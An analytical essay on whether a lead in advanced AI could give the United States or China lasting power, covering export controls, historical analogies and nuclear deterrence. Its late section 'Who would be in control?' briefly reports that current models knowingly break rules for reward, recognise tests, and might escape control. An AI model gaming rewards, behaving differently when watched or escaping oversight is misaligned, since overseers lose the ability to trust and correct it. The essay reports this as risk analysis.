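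According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers anywhere in the world now need a licence to provide advanced chips to a data centre if they know that it will rent more than a set amount of computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H200s, far fewer than developers use to train a frontier model. Data centres that already exceed it have 90 days to obtain a licence. Officials also fear that some of the advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand will end up in China, so the rule requires licences for sending them there, except to American-owned buyers.

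### Do the controls slow China down?

Chinese developers provide some of the best evidence that the controls hurt. In 2024 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. Chinese companies also would not have gone to the trouble of renting chips abroad if they'd had enough at home. Supporters of the controls add that the restrictions on chipmaking machines make it harder for China to replace the chips it can't buy. The Netherlands has never allowed ASML to sell China its most advanced machines, so Chinese factories have to make AI chips with older ones, at higher cost.

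Opponents reply that the controls created a protected market for Nvidia's Chinese competitors. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that its share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 per cent to zero. Money that once paid for Nvidia's research now goes to companies such as Huawei. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of the kind of machine that ASML may not sell them, though it had not yet produced working chips. The shortage of chips has also encouraged Chinese developers to get more from their computing power, as their more efficient version of attention shows.

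The argument about Huawei is persuasive but incomplete. Beijing made self-reliance in chips a goal in 2015, seven years before the controls, and it held up imports of Nvidia's H200 when Washington was willing to allow sales. It would probably have protected its chipmakers even without the controls. But the controls gave China's AI companies, which preferred Nvidia's chips, a strong reason to help Huawei improve its own. The argument about efficiency is weaker, because American companies can copy an efficient method and run it on seven times as much compute.

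The controls have probably reduced China's current access to compute while giving it more reason to build a chip industry that could later make them useless. The size of either effect is hard to judge because nobody can observe what China would have done without the controls. The controls also had large gaps for most of their history, so Chinese developers' success since 2022 tells us little about how they would fare under strict ones.

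### China's own draft controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains that a company would need permission to install a restricted model on computers abroad, but not to let foreigners use it through a website or app. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would have a simpler licensing process. China's commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that the controls were partly meant to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

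The draft suggests that Beijing now considers Chinese AI worth protecting. Washington moved in the opposite direction a month later, when the November rule abolished the export category that the AI Diffusion Rule had created for model weights. Chinese companies have won foreign users largely by giving their models away. If officials use the new powers strictly, they will slow the spread of Chinese technology to American developers but also weaken China's main advantage in other markets.

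### A lead of several months

Based on evidence from the second half of 2026, the best released American models are probably four to nine months ahead of China's, and six months is a reasonable central guess. The lead is smaller on familiar tests and everyday tasks, larger in hacking and on tests that developers have not seen, and much larger in compute. China is ahead in price and open-weight models.

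The lag has shrunk since 2024, but unevenly, because each good Chinese release closes part of the gap and the next American one widens it again. Chinese developers took more than a year to match GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. In January 2025 DeepSeek's R1 outscored a four-month-old OpenAI model on Epoch AI's index. By December the lag had grown again, and DeepSeek's newest model equalled one that Google had released eight months earlier. The lag was still about eight months in CAISI's test of April 2026, then six months for GLM-5.2 in June.

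A six-month lag can also mean more than it used to. Mowshowitz says "the months are denser now", because developers make more progress in each. Whether faster progress could make a lead of months permanent depends on what the leader can do before the follower catches up.

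## What did earlier technological leads bring the countries that held them?

A six-month lead is short by historical standards. For four years, from July 1945 until August 1949, the United States was the only country that could build an atomic bomb, yet this gave it surprisingly little control over other countries. Spain gained far more from steel and horses, which helped a few hundred adventurers begin three centuries of Spanish rule in Mexico.

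### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States had very few bombs for most of those four years. The Department of Energy (1993) counts two at the end of 1945, nine in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher figures, such as 110 for 1948, but shows a similar rise. In early 1947 the stockpile consisted of parts for about seven bombs, and a trained team needed about two days to assemble one. Even the 1949 stockpile had a total explosive force of only 4.2 megatons, less than a third the force of a single hydrogen bomb tested at Bikini in 1954.

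In 1946 the United States offered, on conditions, to give up its monopoly on atomic weapons. A State Department report that March, largely inspired by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, proposed an international agency to own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make bomb material. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the agency would also do advanced research, because inspectors who did no research would not know enough to recognise new threats. Harry Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no country could veto the punishment.

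Baruch presented the plan on 14 June 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the bomb first. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Baruch's plan had the Americans reduce their arsenal only in stages, each after a further step in international control. The Soviet Union would therefore have had to open its mines and plants to foreigners while the United States still had bombs. If the plan had then collapsed, the Americans would have kept their weapons and know-how, and the Soviet programme would have lost years. The United States had no way to bind itself to disarm later, which is what Fearon calls a commitment problem. Moscow also expected to lose most United Nations votes without a veto, because the majority sided with Washington.

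Stalin probably would not have accepted a fairer version of the American plan either. He had launched a crash programme to build his own bomb in August 1945. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* examines documents from his files showing that he approved a proposal for international inspection in November 1946, after a scientific adviser warned that the Soviet Union seemed to oppose any checking. But Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up the bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman wouldn't either. In December 1946 the UN commission endorsed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union was expected to veto it in the Security Council, and the Department of Energy calls it a dead letter by early 1947.

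Some prominent people wanted the United States to use its nuclear monopoly while it lasted. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and Winston Churchill, then out of office, both argued for confronting Stalin before he had a bomb, mostly through an ultimatum backed by the threat of war. The Office of Net Assessment's *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a study for the Pentagon, finds that preventive war was never seriously considered. According to the study, the main reason was probably Americans' strong moral aversion to starting wars. Another was the diplomat George Kennan's argument that Stalin was much less reckless than Hitler.

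There were military reasons too. In May 1949 a committee of American officers estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent. It did not expect the attacks to make the Soviet Union surrender, or to do much to slow a Soviet advance into Western Europe. The United States had sent most of its wartime army home. Even before it had a bomb, the Soviet Union could retaliate against an attack by overrunning America's allies, though it could not yet strike American cities.

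A government can also benefit from a weapon by threatening to use it. According to the Stimson Center's *80 Years with the Bomb*, Truman wanted to stop Stalin from seizing more territory in Manchuria, and perhaps in Japan, in August 1945, and the bomb gave him the upper hand. Stalin did abandon a plan to land on the Japanese island of Hokkaido, though historians disagree about why. Later successes are hard to find. Communists still took over Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and that June Stalin cut the roads and railways to West Berlin. Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, but they could not carry atomic bombs, and an eleven-month airlift saved the city. Few people would have believed a threat to destroy Moscow over the blockade. The bomb may have discouraged Stalin from shooting at the airlift or invading Western Europe, but nobody can show that he meant to do either.

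The United States kept a large numerical advantage in nuclear weapons for years after 1949. Those who think it gave Washington leverage cite cases such as the Cuban missile crisis and the Arab–Israeli war of 1973. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) disputes their reading, arguing that extracting a concession is a different task from deterring an attack and requires a kind of resolve that extra warheads do not supply.

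On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb, in Kazakhstan. American aircraft collected radioactive debris within days, and Truman announced the test on 23 September. American intelligence had considered mid-1953 the most likely date. Spies had helped the Soviet Union build the bomb sooner. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos, gave Moscow a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy. He also passed on American production rates, from which Soviet officials could estimate how few bombs the United States had. The American government did not publish the official figures until 1993, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*.

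Historians usually estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two in building an atomic bomb. The Soviets' hardest task was to find enough uranium and turn it into plutonium, and stolen designs helped less with that. In 1951 Soviet scientists tested a lighter and more powerful bomb of their own design. At Hiroshima the Americans had already revealed the most valuable secret, that such a bomb would work. Without spies, the American monopoly would probably have ended in 1950 or 1951.

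### Britain's factories and Ding's theory of diffusion

Britain's industrial lead lasted much longer. According to Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide*, Britain's share of world manufacturing rose from 1.9 per cent in 1750 to 22.9 per cent in 1880, while China's fell from 32.8 to 12.5 per cent. In the Opium War of 1839–42, steam-powered gunboats helped Britain force China to open its ports and cede Hong Kong. But industry never gave Britain that kind of power over France, Russia or the United States, which could copy British machines and arm themselves.

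To stop other countries from copying its technology, Britain barred skilled artisans from emigrating until 1824 and restricted exports of textile machinery until 1843. Samuel Slater, who had trained in a Derbyshire cotton mill, memorised the machines' designs, sailed for America in 1789 and built copies in Rhode Island.

By 1900 the United States had passed Britain in manufacturing, with 23.6 per cent of world output to Britain's 18.5 per cent. According to *The decline and fall of Britain* in Works in Progress, American industrial workers were already 50 per cent more productive than British ones in 1870, and were twice as productive by the First World War. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts notes that Germany had also overtaken Britain in industrial productivity by 1913. He says the old charge that late Victorian Britain "failed" is much disputed but not completely refuted. Population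 explains part of the change. The United States had nearly twice as many people as Britain by 1900, and Britain still manufactured over 40 per cent more per person because a far larger share of its people worked in industry.

Many scholars have traced the rise and fall of great powers to leading sectors, the few new industries that grow fastest in each period. On this view, a country becomes dominant through "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors", in the words of the political scientist Daniel Drezner, quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony*. Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that power instead goes to the country that best spreads a general-purpose technology through its economy. Such a technology, like electricity, keeps improving, has uses in most industries and makes other inventions more valuable.

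The two theories differ on the late nineteenth century. Germany led in chemicals, one of the most advanced industries of the time, but the United States became the most productive economy. Ding attributes this to American manufacturers spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts through many industries. In the 1980s Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics and seemed about to overtake the Americans. But the United States spread computers through its economy faster than Japan did, and its productivity boomed in the 1990s. Ding argues that the winner in each case had trained many ordinary engineers, Britain through night lectures at mechanics' institutes and the United States later through computer science degrees. The gains often arrive decades after the invention.

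Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, praise Ding's theory but find gaps in it. Drezner objects that nobody can reliably identify a general-purpose technology in advance, which makes the theory more useful to historians than to governments. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen want Ding to say beforehand which institutions will spread a technology well, instead of inferring it from the results. David Kang thinks Japan was too small to catch up, whereas China has four times the American population. Ding replies that Japan's economy reached 71 per cent of the size of America's in the early 1990s, while China's is now about 65 per cent.

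Ding's account fits Britain's decline and Japan's failure to overtake the United States better than the older theory, but it rests on only a few cases, which concern prosperity more than military power. The atomic bomb, for example, mattered within weeks of its first test, without having to spread through the economy. If AI behaves like electricity, a six-month lead in the best models will matter less than how well businesses use them. Ding expects the United States to do this better than China because software skills are more widespread in its economy.

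### Conquest by small forces

The Spanish and Portuguese conquests of the sixteenth century are the best evidence that a modest lead can bring great power. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who stresses that he is not a historian, compared three of them in 2020. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and 13 horses, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell within about two years. Francisco Pizarro invaded the much larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. Afonso de Albuquerque seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal in about seven years, usually with about a thousand European soldiers and sometimes against enemies with more cannon. Kokotajlo attributes these victories to better weapons combined with more experience of conquest and diplomacy.

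Cortés won with far more than 500 men. By Kokotajlo's own figures, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local allies in the final assault. According to *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021), the conquest would have been impossible without those allies, above all the people of Tlaxcala, who had resisted the Aztecs for decades. Aztec rulers taxed the cities they defeated but largely let them govern themselves. The Tlaxcalans expected similar treatment from the Spanish, but the Spanish wanted direct control.

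Disease also contributed greatly to the Spanish conquests. Smallpox killed 5 to 8 million people in Mexico in 1519–20, according to *Megadrought and Megadeath in 16th Century Mexico* (Acuna-Soto, Stahle and colleagues, 2002). *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention* puts Mexico's earlier population at about 25 million and adds that smallpox reached the Inca empire before the Spanish did. It probably killed the emperor, whose sons were fighting over the succession when Pizarro arrived.

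Kokotajlo answers that smallpox struck Cortés's allies as well as his enemies, and that Albuquerque had no help from disease. But Albuquerque captured ports rather than empires. J. C. Sharman argues in *Myths of military revolution* that before industrialisation Europeans expanded mainly by finding local allies and deferring to powerful rulers, and that new weapons and tactics mattered little. Europeans conquered much more in the Americas, where epidemics had wrecked the states they faced, than in Asia. Two more epidemics, beginning in 1545 and 1576, killed another 7 to 17 million people in Mexico, which probably helped Spanish rule to last.

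Peoples who had time to copy the invaders did better. The Mapuche of southern Chile took up horses and held off the Spanish for over two centuries. Ethiopia bought modern rifles and artillery from Europeans, destroyed an Italian army at Adwa in 1896, and kept its independence for another forty years. In 1898, at Omdurman in Sudan, a British-led army with machine guns killed more than 10,000 men and lost about 50.

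### Chokepoints in finance and chipmaking

Control of a network can outlast the industrial lead that created it. Sterling remained one of the world's main currencies for decades after the United States had overtaken Britain in manufacturing. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) shows how governments exploit such positions. Payment and communication networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because new users join where others already are. A government with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it or cut off enemies. After the September 2001 attacks, American officials searched for terrorist money in the records of SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure. Farrell and Newman argue that the imbalances of power in these networks last a long time.

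Edward Fishman, a former American sanctions official, says that a country needs a near monopoly to control a chokepoint. The dollar is used in almost 90 per cent of foreign exchange transactions, and Nvidia has more than 85 per cent of the market for AI chips. China has a similar share of rare-earth refining.

Even a near monopoly gives its holder only limited power to make other countries comply. Iran accepted restrictions on its nuclear programme in 2015, after sanctions had roughly halved its oil exports. Russia lost access to about $300 billion of its reserves in 2022 but kept fighting in Ukraine. Sanctions seem to work better when the demand is narrow and the target can meet it without giving up what it values most.

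Using a chokepoint also gives its targets a reason to escape it. In 2020 the United States stopped chipmakers everywhere from using American technology to make Huawei's most advanced chips, and the company's revenue fell by more than a quarter the following year. By 2023 Huawei was selling a phone with an advanced processor made in China. Farrell and Newman conclude in Foreign Affairs' *The Weaponized World Economy* that the United States, which exploited chokepoints alone for more than two decades, must now defend itself against other countries' chokepoints. In *China's Long Economic War*, Zongyuan Zoe Liu (2025) warns that China still has legal weapons in reserve, so its willingness to postpone restrictions after the Busan meeting was not weakness.

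### What decided the outcome

The size of the technological gap was a poor guide to how much control it brought:

| Lead | Gap | Speed of copying | Will to use it | Loser's means of retaliation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1945–49 | Huge, but few bombs | Four years | Weak | Soviet army in Europe | Little control |
| British industry, to 1880 | Large | Decades | Strong against weak states | Strong only among great powers | Empire, but no control of rivals |
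| Spain in Mexico, from 1519 | Moderate, plus smallpox | Too slow to help | Very strong | Very little after 1521 | 300 years of rule |
| Portugal in Asia, from 1506 | Small | Fast | Strong | Strong on land | Ports and sea routes |
| Dollar payments | Near monopoly | Very slow | Strong since 2001 | Mostly weak | Lasting leverage |
| Advanced chips, since 2022 | Near monopoly | Still under way | Strong but inconsistent | Rare earths | Slower rival; tariff truce |

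A lead brought the most control when its holder could finish using it before the other side could copy it or retaliate. Cortés conquered the Aztec Empire in about two years. To use its nuclear monopoly this way, the United States would have needed far more bombs than it could build in the four years the monopoly lasted. By 1952, when it had 841, the Soviet Union had been a nuclear power for three years. A government's willingness to use a lead also depends partly on what it expects to lose by doing so. American leaders might have found preventive war harder to reject if they had expected to win quickly without losing Western Europe, so their restraint in the 1940s is uncertain evidence of how a government with a safer option would behave.

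These cases can suggest what to look for in a new technology, but they can't be used to estimate how likely an outcome is. People remember Cortés better than the many expeditions that failed, and in hindsight it is easy to judge that a gap was large or a loser helpless. Gavin (2019) observes in *Nuclear Weapons and American Grand Strategy* that good historians embrace uncertainty and context, which disappoints policymakers who want direct lessons. The nuclear monopoly happened only once, under one president, just after a world war. None of these leads helped its holder invent the next generation of the technology much faster than rivals could copy the last, but a lead in advanced AI might.

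## Could a lead in advanced AI give one country lasting control?

A country with the best AI can use it to develop better AI, so some writers conclude that a lead of a few months could grow until one country permanently dominated all the others. Their argument concerns three outcomes that are easy to confuse.

A temporary lead means having better technology than anyone else until others catch up, as the United States has in frontier AI now. A decisive strategic advantage is superiority great enough for one actor to impose its will on all others, including nuclear powers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in *Superintelligence* (2014) as advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Lasting control is dominance that a country can keep indefinitely. A country could lead for years without gaining a decisive advantage, or gain one and lose it a few months later.

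Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the idea to the United States and China in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive", even against a country with nuclear weapons. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang compared a country with sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call this family of views the dominance doctrine. The full argument has six premises:

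1. AI speeds up AI research, so a small lead widens.
2. The leader can quickly turn better AI into military or economic power.
3. The leader can defeat nuclear retaliation.
4. Rivals neither steal the technology nor intervene in time.
5. The leader keeps control of its own AI.
6. The leader can make its position permanent.

### How a six-month lead could widen

If the capability of the best AI doubles every six months, a country that stays six months ahead has AI twice as capable as its rival's, both now and in ten years.

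Now suppose AI does the research, so that progress speeds up as AI improves. A simple formula with this property is 1/(T − t), where t is today's date and T is the date at which the formula would give infinity. With time in years, the leader is ahead of a rival on the same path by a factor of 1 + 0.5/(T − t):

| Time left before T | Lead if capability doubles every six months | Lead if capability grows as 1/(T − t) |
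|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 | 1.5 |
| 6 months | 2 | 2 |
| 1 month | 2 | 7 |
| 1 week | 2 | 27 |

The leader never gets more than six months ahead, but those six months come to contain far more progress.

Actual progress could not become infinite. It would fall below this curve once developers ran short of chips, electricity or time for experiments, or once AI neared whatever limits it has. A rival on the same path would reach the same level six months later, so the leader would have only about six months to use its advantage, however large, unless it could hold the rival back.

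It is still unclear how close AI is to doing its own research. *Automating AI Research*, by Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026), argues that AI can already automate a major part of the work. It cites tests by the evaluation group METR, which estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by the time they would take a skilled person. That length rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in 2026.

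A computer can check the answers to most of those tasks. Choosing what to investigate and judging an ambiguous result seem harder to automate. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which AI agents tried to answer the central questions of unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars of compute. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

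Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* breaks research at a frontier AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. Repeating the exercise would show whether the human share of the work is shrinking, though the ratings are Epoch AI's own judgements.

For now, AI seems to be speeding up human researchers rather than replacing them. If people still have to do a fifth of the work at their old speed, research can go at most five times faster, however good the AI becomes. An accelerating curve like the one in the table requires the human share to keep shrinking towards zero. That may happen soon, given how fast the models are improving, but the evidence from 2026 does not show that it has.

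Diminishing returns may also make a lead hard to keep. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, cite the argument that each further gain takes more compute and data than the last, so advancing the frontier takes more resources than catching up with it. They add that AI might escape this limit by inventing more efficient ways to train its successors. In a pitch to investors quoted by Amadori and colleagues, Anthropic predicted that companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". No such gap had opened by late 2026, although the prediction concerned later models.

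### From better AI to greater wealth

The world economy has grown by about 3 per cent a year since 1900, doubling every 20 to 30 years. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, asked whether AI could raise growth to 30 per cent a year, which would double the economy every two or three years. The main reason to think it could is that AI, unlike human workers, can be manufactured. If AI could do nearly every job, extra output would pay for more AI, which would produce still more output.

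Economists disagree about how likely AI is to cause explosive growth. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a sceptic points out that American growth stayed at around 2 per cent a year through electrification, the chemical revolution and computers. His opponent replies that none of those inventions could substitute for human labour in general. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) examines nine objections, including regulation and bottlenecks in production. It finds most of them unlikely to be decisive but concludes that nobody should be highly confident of explosive growth. According to a model from RAND, an American think tank, adopting AI agents could raise annual growth by 3.8 percentage points. An economy that would otherwise grow by 2 per cent a year would then double in about 12 years instead of 35, which would be extraordinary but far from explosive.

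Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will spread through the economy over decades, because organisations change their habits slowly even when a technology already works. This agrees with Ding's account of earlier technologies. The analogy would weaken if AI could do nearly any job without much human help, because employers would no longer have to wait for their staff to learn to use it, though they would still have to wait for factories, power stations and permits.

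A six-month lead would not give a country much power, even if its growth were explosive. Suppose the leader's economy grows at 30 per cent a year for six months while its rival's grows at 3 per cent, and then the rival matches the leader's growth rate. The leader's economy would gain only about 12 per cent relative to its rival's. If the rival never sped up, the leader's economy would grow about tenfold relative to its rival's in ten years. The length of the lead therefore matters at least as much as the leader's growth rate.

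### Could one country outgrow the rest?

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson describes how one country could dominate the world without attacking anyone. If countries grow at the same steady rate, the ratio between their economies never changes. But if AI makes growth speed up as an economy gets larger, the largest economy grows fastest and its lead widens.

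Suppose two trading blocs start with 60 and 40 per cent of world output, have no contact with each other, and each have a percentage growth rate proportional to their own output. The larger bloc starts at 1.5 times the size of the smaller, and under this formula its output would eventually become infinite. Halfway to that date it is twice the size of the smaller bloc, nine-tenths of the way there it is 6 times the size, and 99 per cent of the way there it is 51 times the size.

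Davidson thinks a country or bloc needs more than half of world output before it can pull away. If a smaller one cut itself off, other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, but an early lead in AI might take it past half. Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Davidson estimates that a comparable rise would take the American share to about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

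Davidson finds one objection most convincing, which is that other countries would copy the leader's technology. American AI companies would earn most by selling their services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. An American AI might, for instance, teach workers in a German factory to build advanced robots, which would then be in Germany. To prevent this, Washington would have to block very profitable sales by its own companies. Davidson thinks the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks the likeliest case is an alliance of democracies tightening its existing export controls on chips.

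*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) models the same contest between two economies. Better AI leads to wider use, wider use improves the AI, and the extra income pays for more hardware, while imitation helps the follower catch up. When the leader had a six-month head start, it was at least a hundred times richer than the follower after twenty years in about half of the simulations, and its lead faded away in about a fifth.

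Sytsma drew the strength of each effect at random from wide ranges, so these shares are not probabilities. One effect determines whether a technology gap shrinks or grows by itself, and its strength ranged from −0.30 to 0.50. About five-eighths of the draws were above zero, which means those runs assumed a gap that grows by itself. They produced 96 per cent of the hundredfold leads. The other 4 per cent are more informative because in them the leader pulled far ahead without self-improving AI, mostly by reinvesting its extra income in hardware.

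### Superiority over whom?

The leader's opponent in a war would also have advanced AI, although people who imagine such a war often picture superintelligence against today's armies. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate the point with numbered levels of capability. A country with level 30 AI might well defeat one with level 15 AI, but it would not necessarily defeat one with level 29 AI.

How many levels a six-month lead would span depends on how progress accelerates. If capability doubles every six months, the rival is one doubling behind. On the accelerating curve, the rival is nearly three doublings behind at one month before T. Either way, the rival could use its own AI to repair flaws in its software, design decoys and speed up its factories.

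The leader would also need time to build weapons. In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the bargaining theorist Fearon argues that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm requires factories, supply chains and trained units. Setting these up takes thousands of small decisions by people who want different things. Hacking is the most likely exception, because attack software needs no factory. Fearon suspects that once several states have advanced AI, it will favour defenders on land, since attackers have to cross open ground under more accurate fire.

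### Could AI defeat nuclear retaliation?

A nuclear rival could still destroy the leader's cities after losing every conventional battle. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) therefore argues that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if it undermined nuclear deterrence. A LawAI commentary similarly concludes that the winner of the AI race will not "rule the world" unless deterrence is undermined. To do that, the leader would have to remove its rival's second-strike capability by destroying the rival's weapons before launch or stopping them in flight.

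Submarines are the hardest nuclear forces to destroy in a first strike. Radar and light penetrate only a short way into seawater, so navies mainly listen for submarines, but modern ones are very quiet. AI might detect a submarine by combining faint signals from underwater microphones, drones and satellites, but the attacker would first have to spread those sensors across the oceans. It would then have to track every submarine, missile truck, bomber and hidden store of warheads at the same time, and strike them all together.

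Suppose a country has ten missile submarines at sea, and an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of sinking each. If the outcomes are independent, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one survives. One American submarine of this kind carries about 20 missiles. To bring the risk of any surviving below 1 per cent, the attacker would need a 99.9 per cent chance of sinking each one. In reality the outcomes would probably not be independent, because an attacker with a very good detection method might find every submarine, or might miss them all if the method had a hidden flaw. No government could rehearse the attack to find out which would happen, so Fearon doubts that even AGI could give the leading country a reliable estimate of its chances.

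A missile shield would have a similar problem. If China launched 500 warheads and the shield stopped 99 per cent of them, five would still get through. Aschenbrenner suggested that robot factories could produce thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. Fearon replies that the attacker can also make interception harder by using missiles that change course unpredictably and decoys, which lower the attacker's costs and multiply the number of objects the defender must track. A country could also avoid the shield by smuggling in small nuclear devices, as traffickers smuggle drugs, or by hiding them on the seabed. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because it fears American missile defences.

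A country might instead use AI to attack the communications that carry launch orders. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes a possible "wonder weapon" that could break through cyber defences and disable an enemy's command systems. Fearon expects such damage to be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before its rival recovered. Governments can also disconnect launch systems from outside networks and use printed tables of random codes. If better sensors ever made submarines easy to find in the oceans, Fearon notes, countries could move them into large lakes such as Superior, Baikal or Qinghai, out of reach of enemy navies.

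Most of Fearon's countermeasures are plausible, but some would take a long time. A country can disperse its missile trucks within hours, but a new class of submarines takes a decade or more to build. If AI made submarines trackable within a few months, the defender might have to rely on what it had already built. China would be more exposed than the United States because it has far fewer warheads and missile submarines.

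Rendall and colleagues make a broader objection to Fearon, who doubts the value of defining an intelligence that nobody can yet conceive of. They reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. The objection is fair, but it is no reason to think that superintelligence would find a way to disarm a nuclear power. Deterrence can also survive a good deal of technical progress, because it depends on the attacker's doubts. A government that believed its first strike had a 95 per cent chance of preventing retaliation would still face a 1-in-20 chance of losing some of its cities.

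Nuclear deterrence would not protect a country against every loss. Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. North Korea has 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its weapons make an invasion very unlikely because its government would risk almost anything to survive. The same weapons would do less to protect a distant island or a share of a foreign market. A country with much better AI might therefore win many smaller disputes with a nuclear rival without being able to conquer it.

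### Theft at human speed

A rival that stole the leader's best model could close most of the gap in a day. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level scale for AI companies' security, on which only the highest level would withstand a determined attack by a leading state. They reported in 2025 that most experts put the companies at level 2 or 3, and thought no quick fix would raise them to level 4 or 5. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues more generally that AI capabilities spread too fast for any lead to last.

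Abiri's evidence comes from a market in which companies sell access to their best models and publish some of their methods. A government that wanted to dominate the world would probably keep its best model secret. Spies could still steal it, but might not do so fast enough. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* notes that people leak and spy at human speed, while AI research might move much faster. If theft left a rival three months behind instead of six, the leader's advantage one month before T would fall from a factor of 7 to a factor of 4.

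A stolen model also needs chips to run on. The United States has much more compute than China, so it could run far more copies of the same model. Theft would therefore help China much more in a field where a few copies are enough, such as designing countermeasures, than in one that needs millions.

Rivals could also try to sabotage the leader's data centres or threaten to attack them. Sytsma simulated what would happen if the follower restricted the leader's technology and hardware once the leader was five times richer. This prevented a hundredfold gap in only 3 to 12 per cent of cases where AI was improving itself, depending on how strict the restrictions were, and in 30 to 93 per cent of cases where it was not. A rival that waits for proof that it is losing may therefore act too late, although the model leaves out war and alliances.

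### Who would be in control?

The argument assumes that the country that builds superintelligence can control it. Amadori and colleagues identify this assumption as the main difference between people who expect one country to dominate the world and people who expect superintelligence to disempower or kill everyone. Both groups expect AI to progress very fast and become enormously powerful.

A country that leads in advanced AI may not be able to control it. Developers train a model by rewarding what it does, so they may not know why it does it, and a model that behaves well in training may behave differently elsewhere. Rendall and colleagues cite evidence that current models sometimes knowingly break rules to obtain a reward, and that they can often tell when someone is testing them. In a 2023 survey they quote, 40 per cent of AI researchers put the chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043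 at 50 per cent or more. This evidence does not prove that control will fail, but a government cannot assume it will succeed merely because its own companies built the system.

Katzke and Futerman point out that an AI able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat the country that built it, if it escaped control. Losing control is more plausible if AI improves very quickly, because the same rapid progress that would turn a small lead into a large one would leave the least time to find and correct mistakes.

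It is also unclear who within the United States or China would hold that control. Private companies build America's best models, so power might go to a company's executives, or to a few officials who took over its systems. Katzke and Futerman think the concentration of power needed to win such a race would probably be incompatible with American democracy. Chinese citizens might likewise have little say over an AI that Beijing controlled.

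### Could anyone make it permanent?

Bostrom used "singleton" to mean a world order in which one decision-maker at the top can prevent any threat to its supremacy. Past empires never achieved this. Their enemies copied their weapons, their provinces rebelled, their generals changed sides and their heirs fought over the succession.

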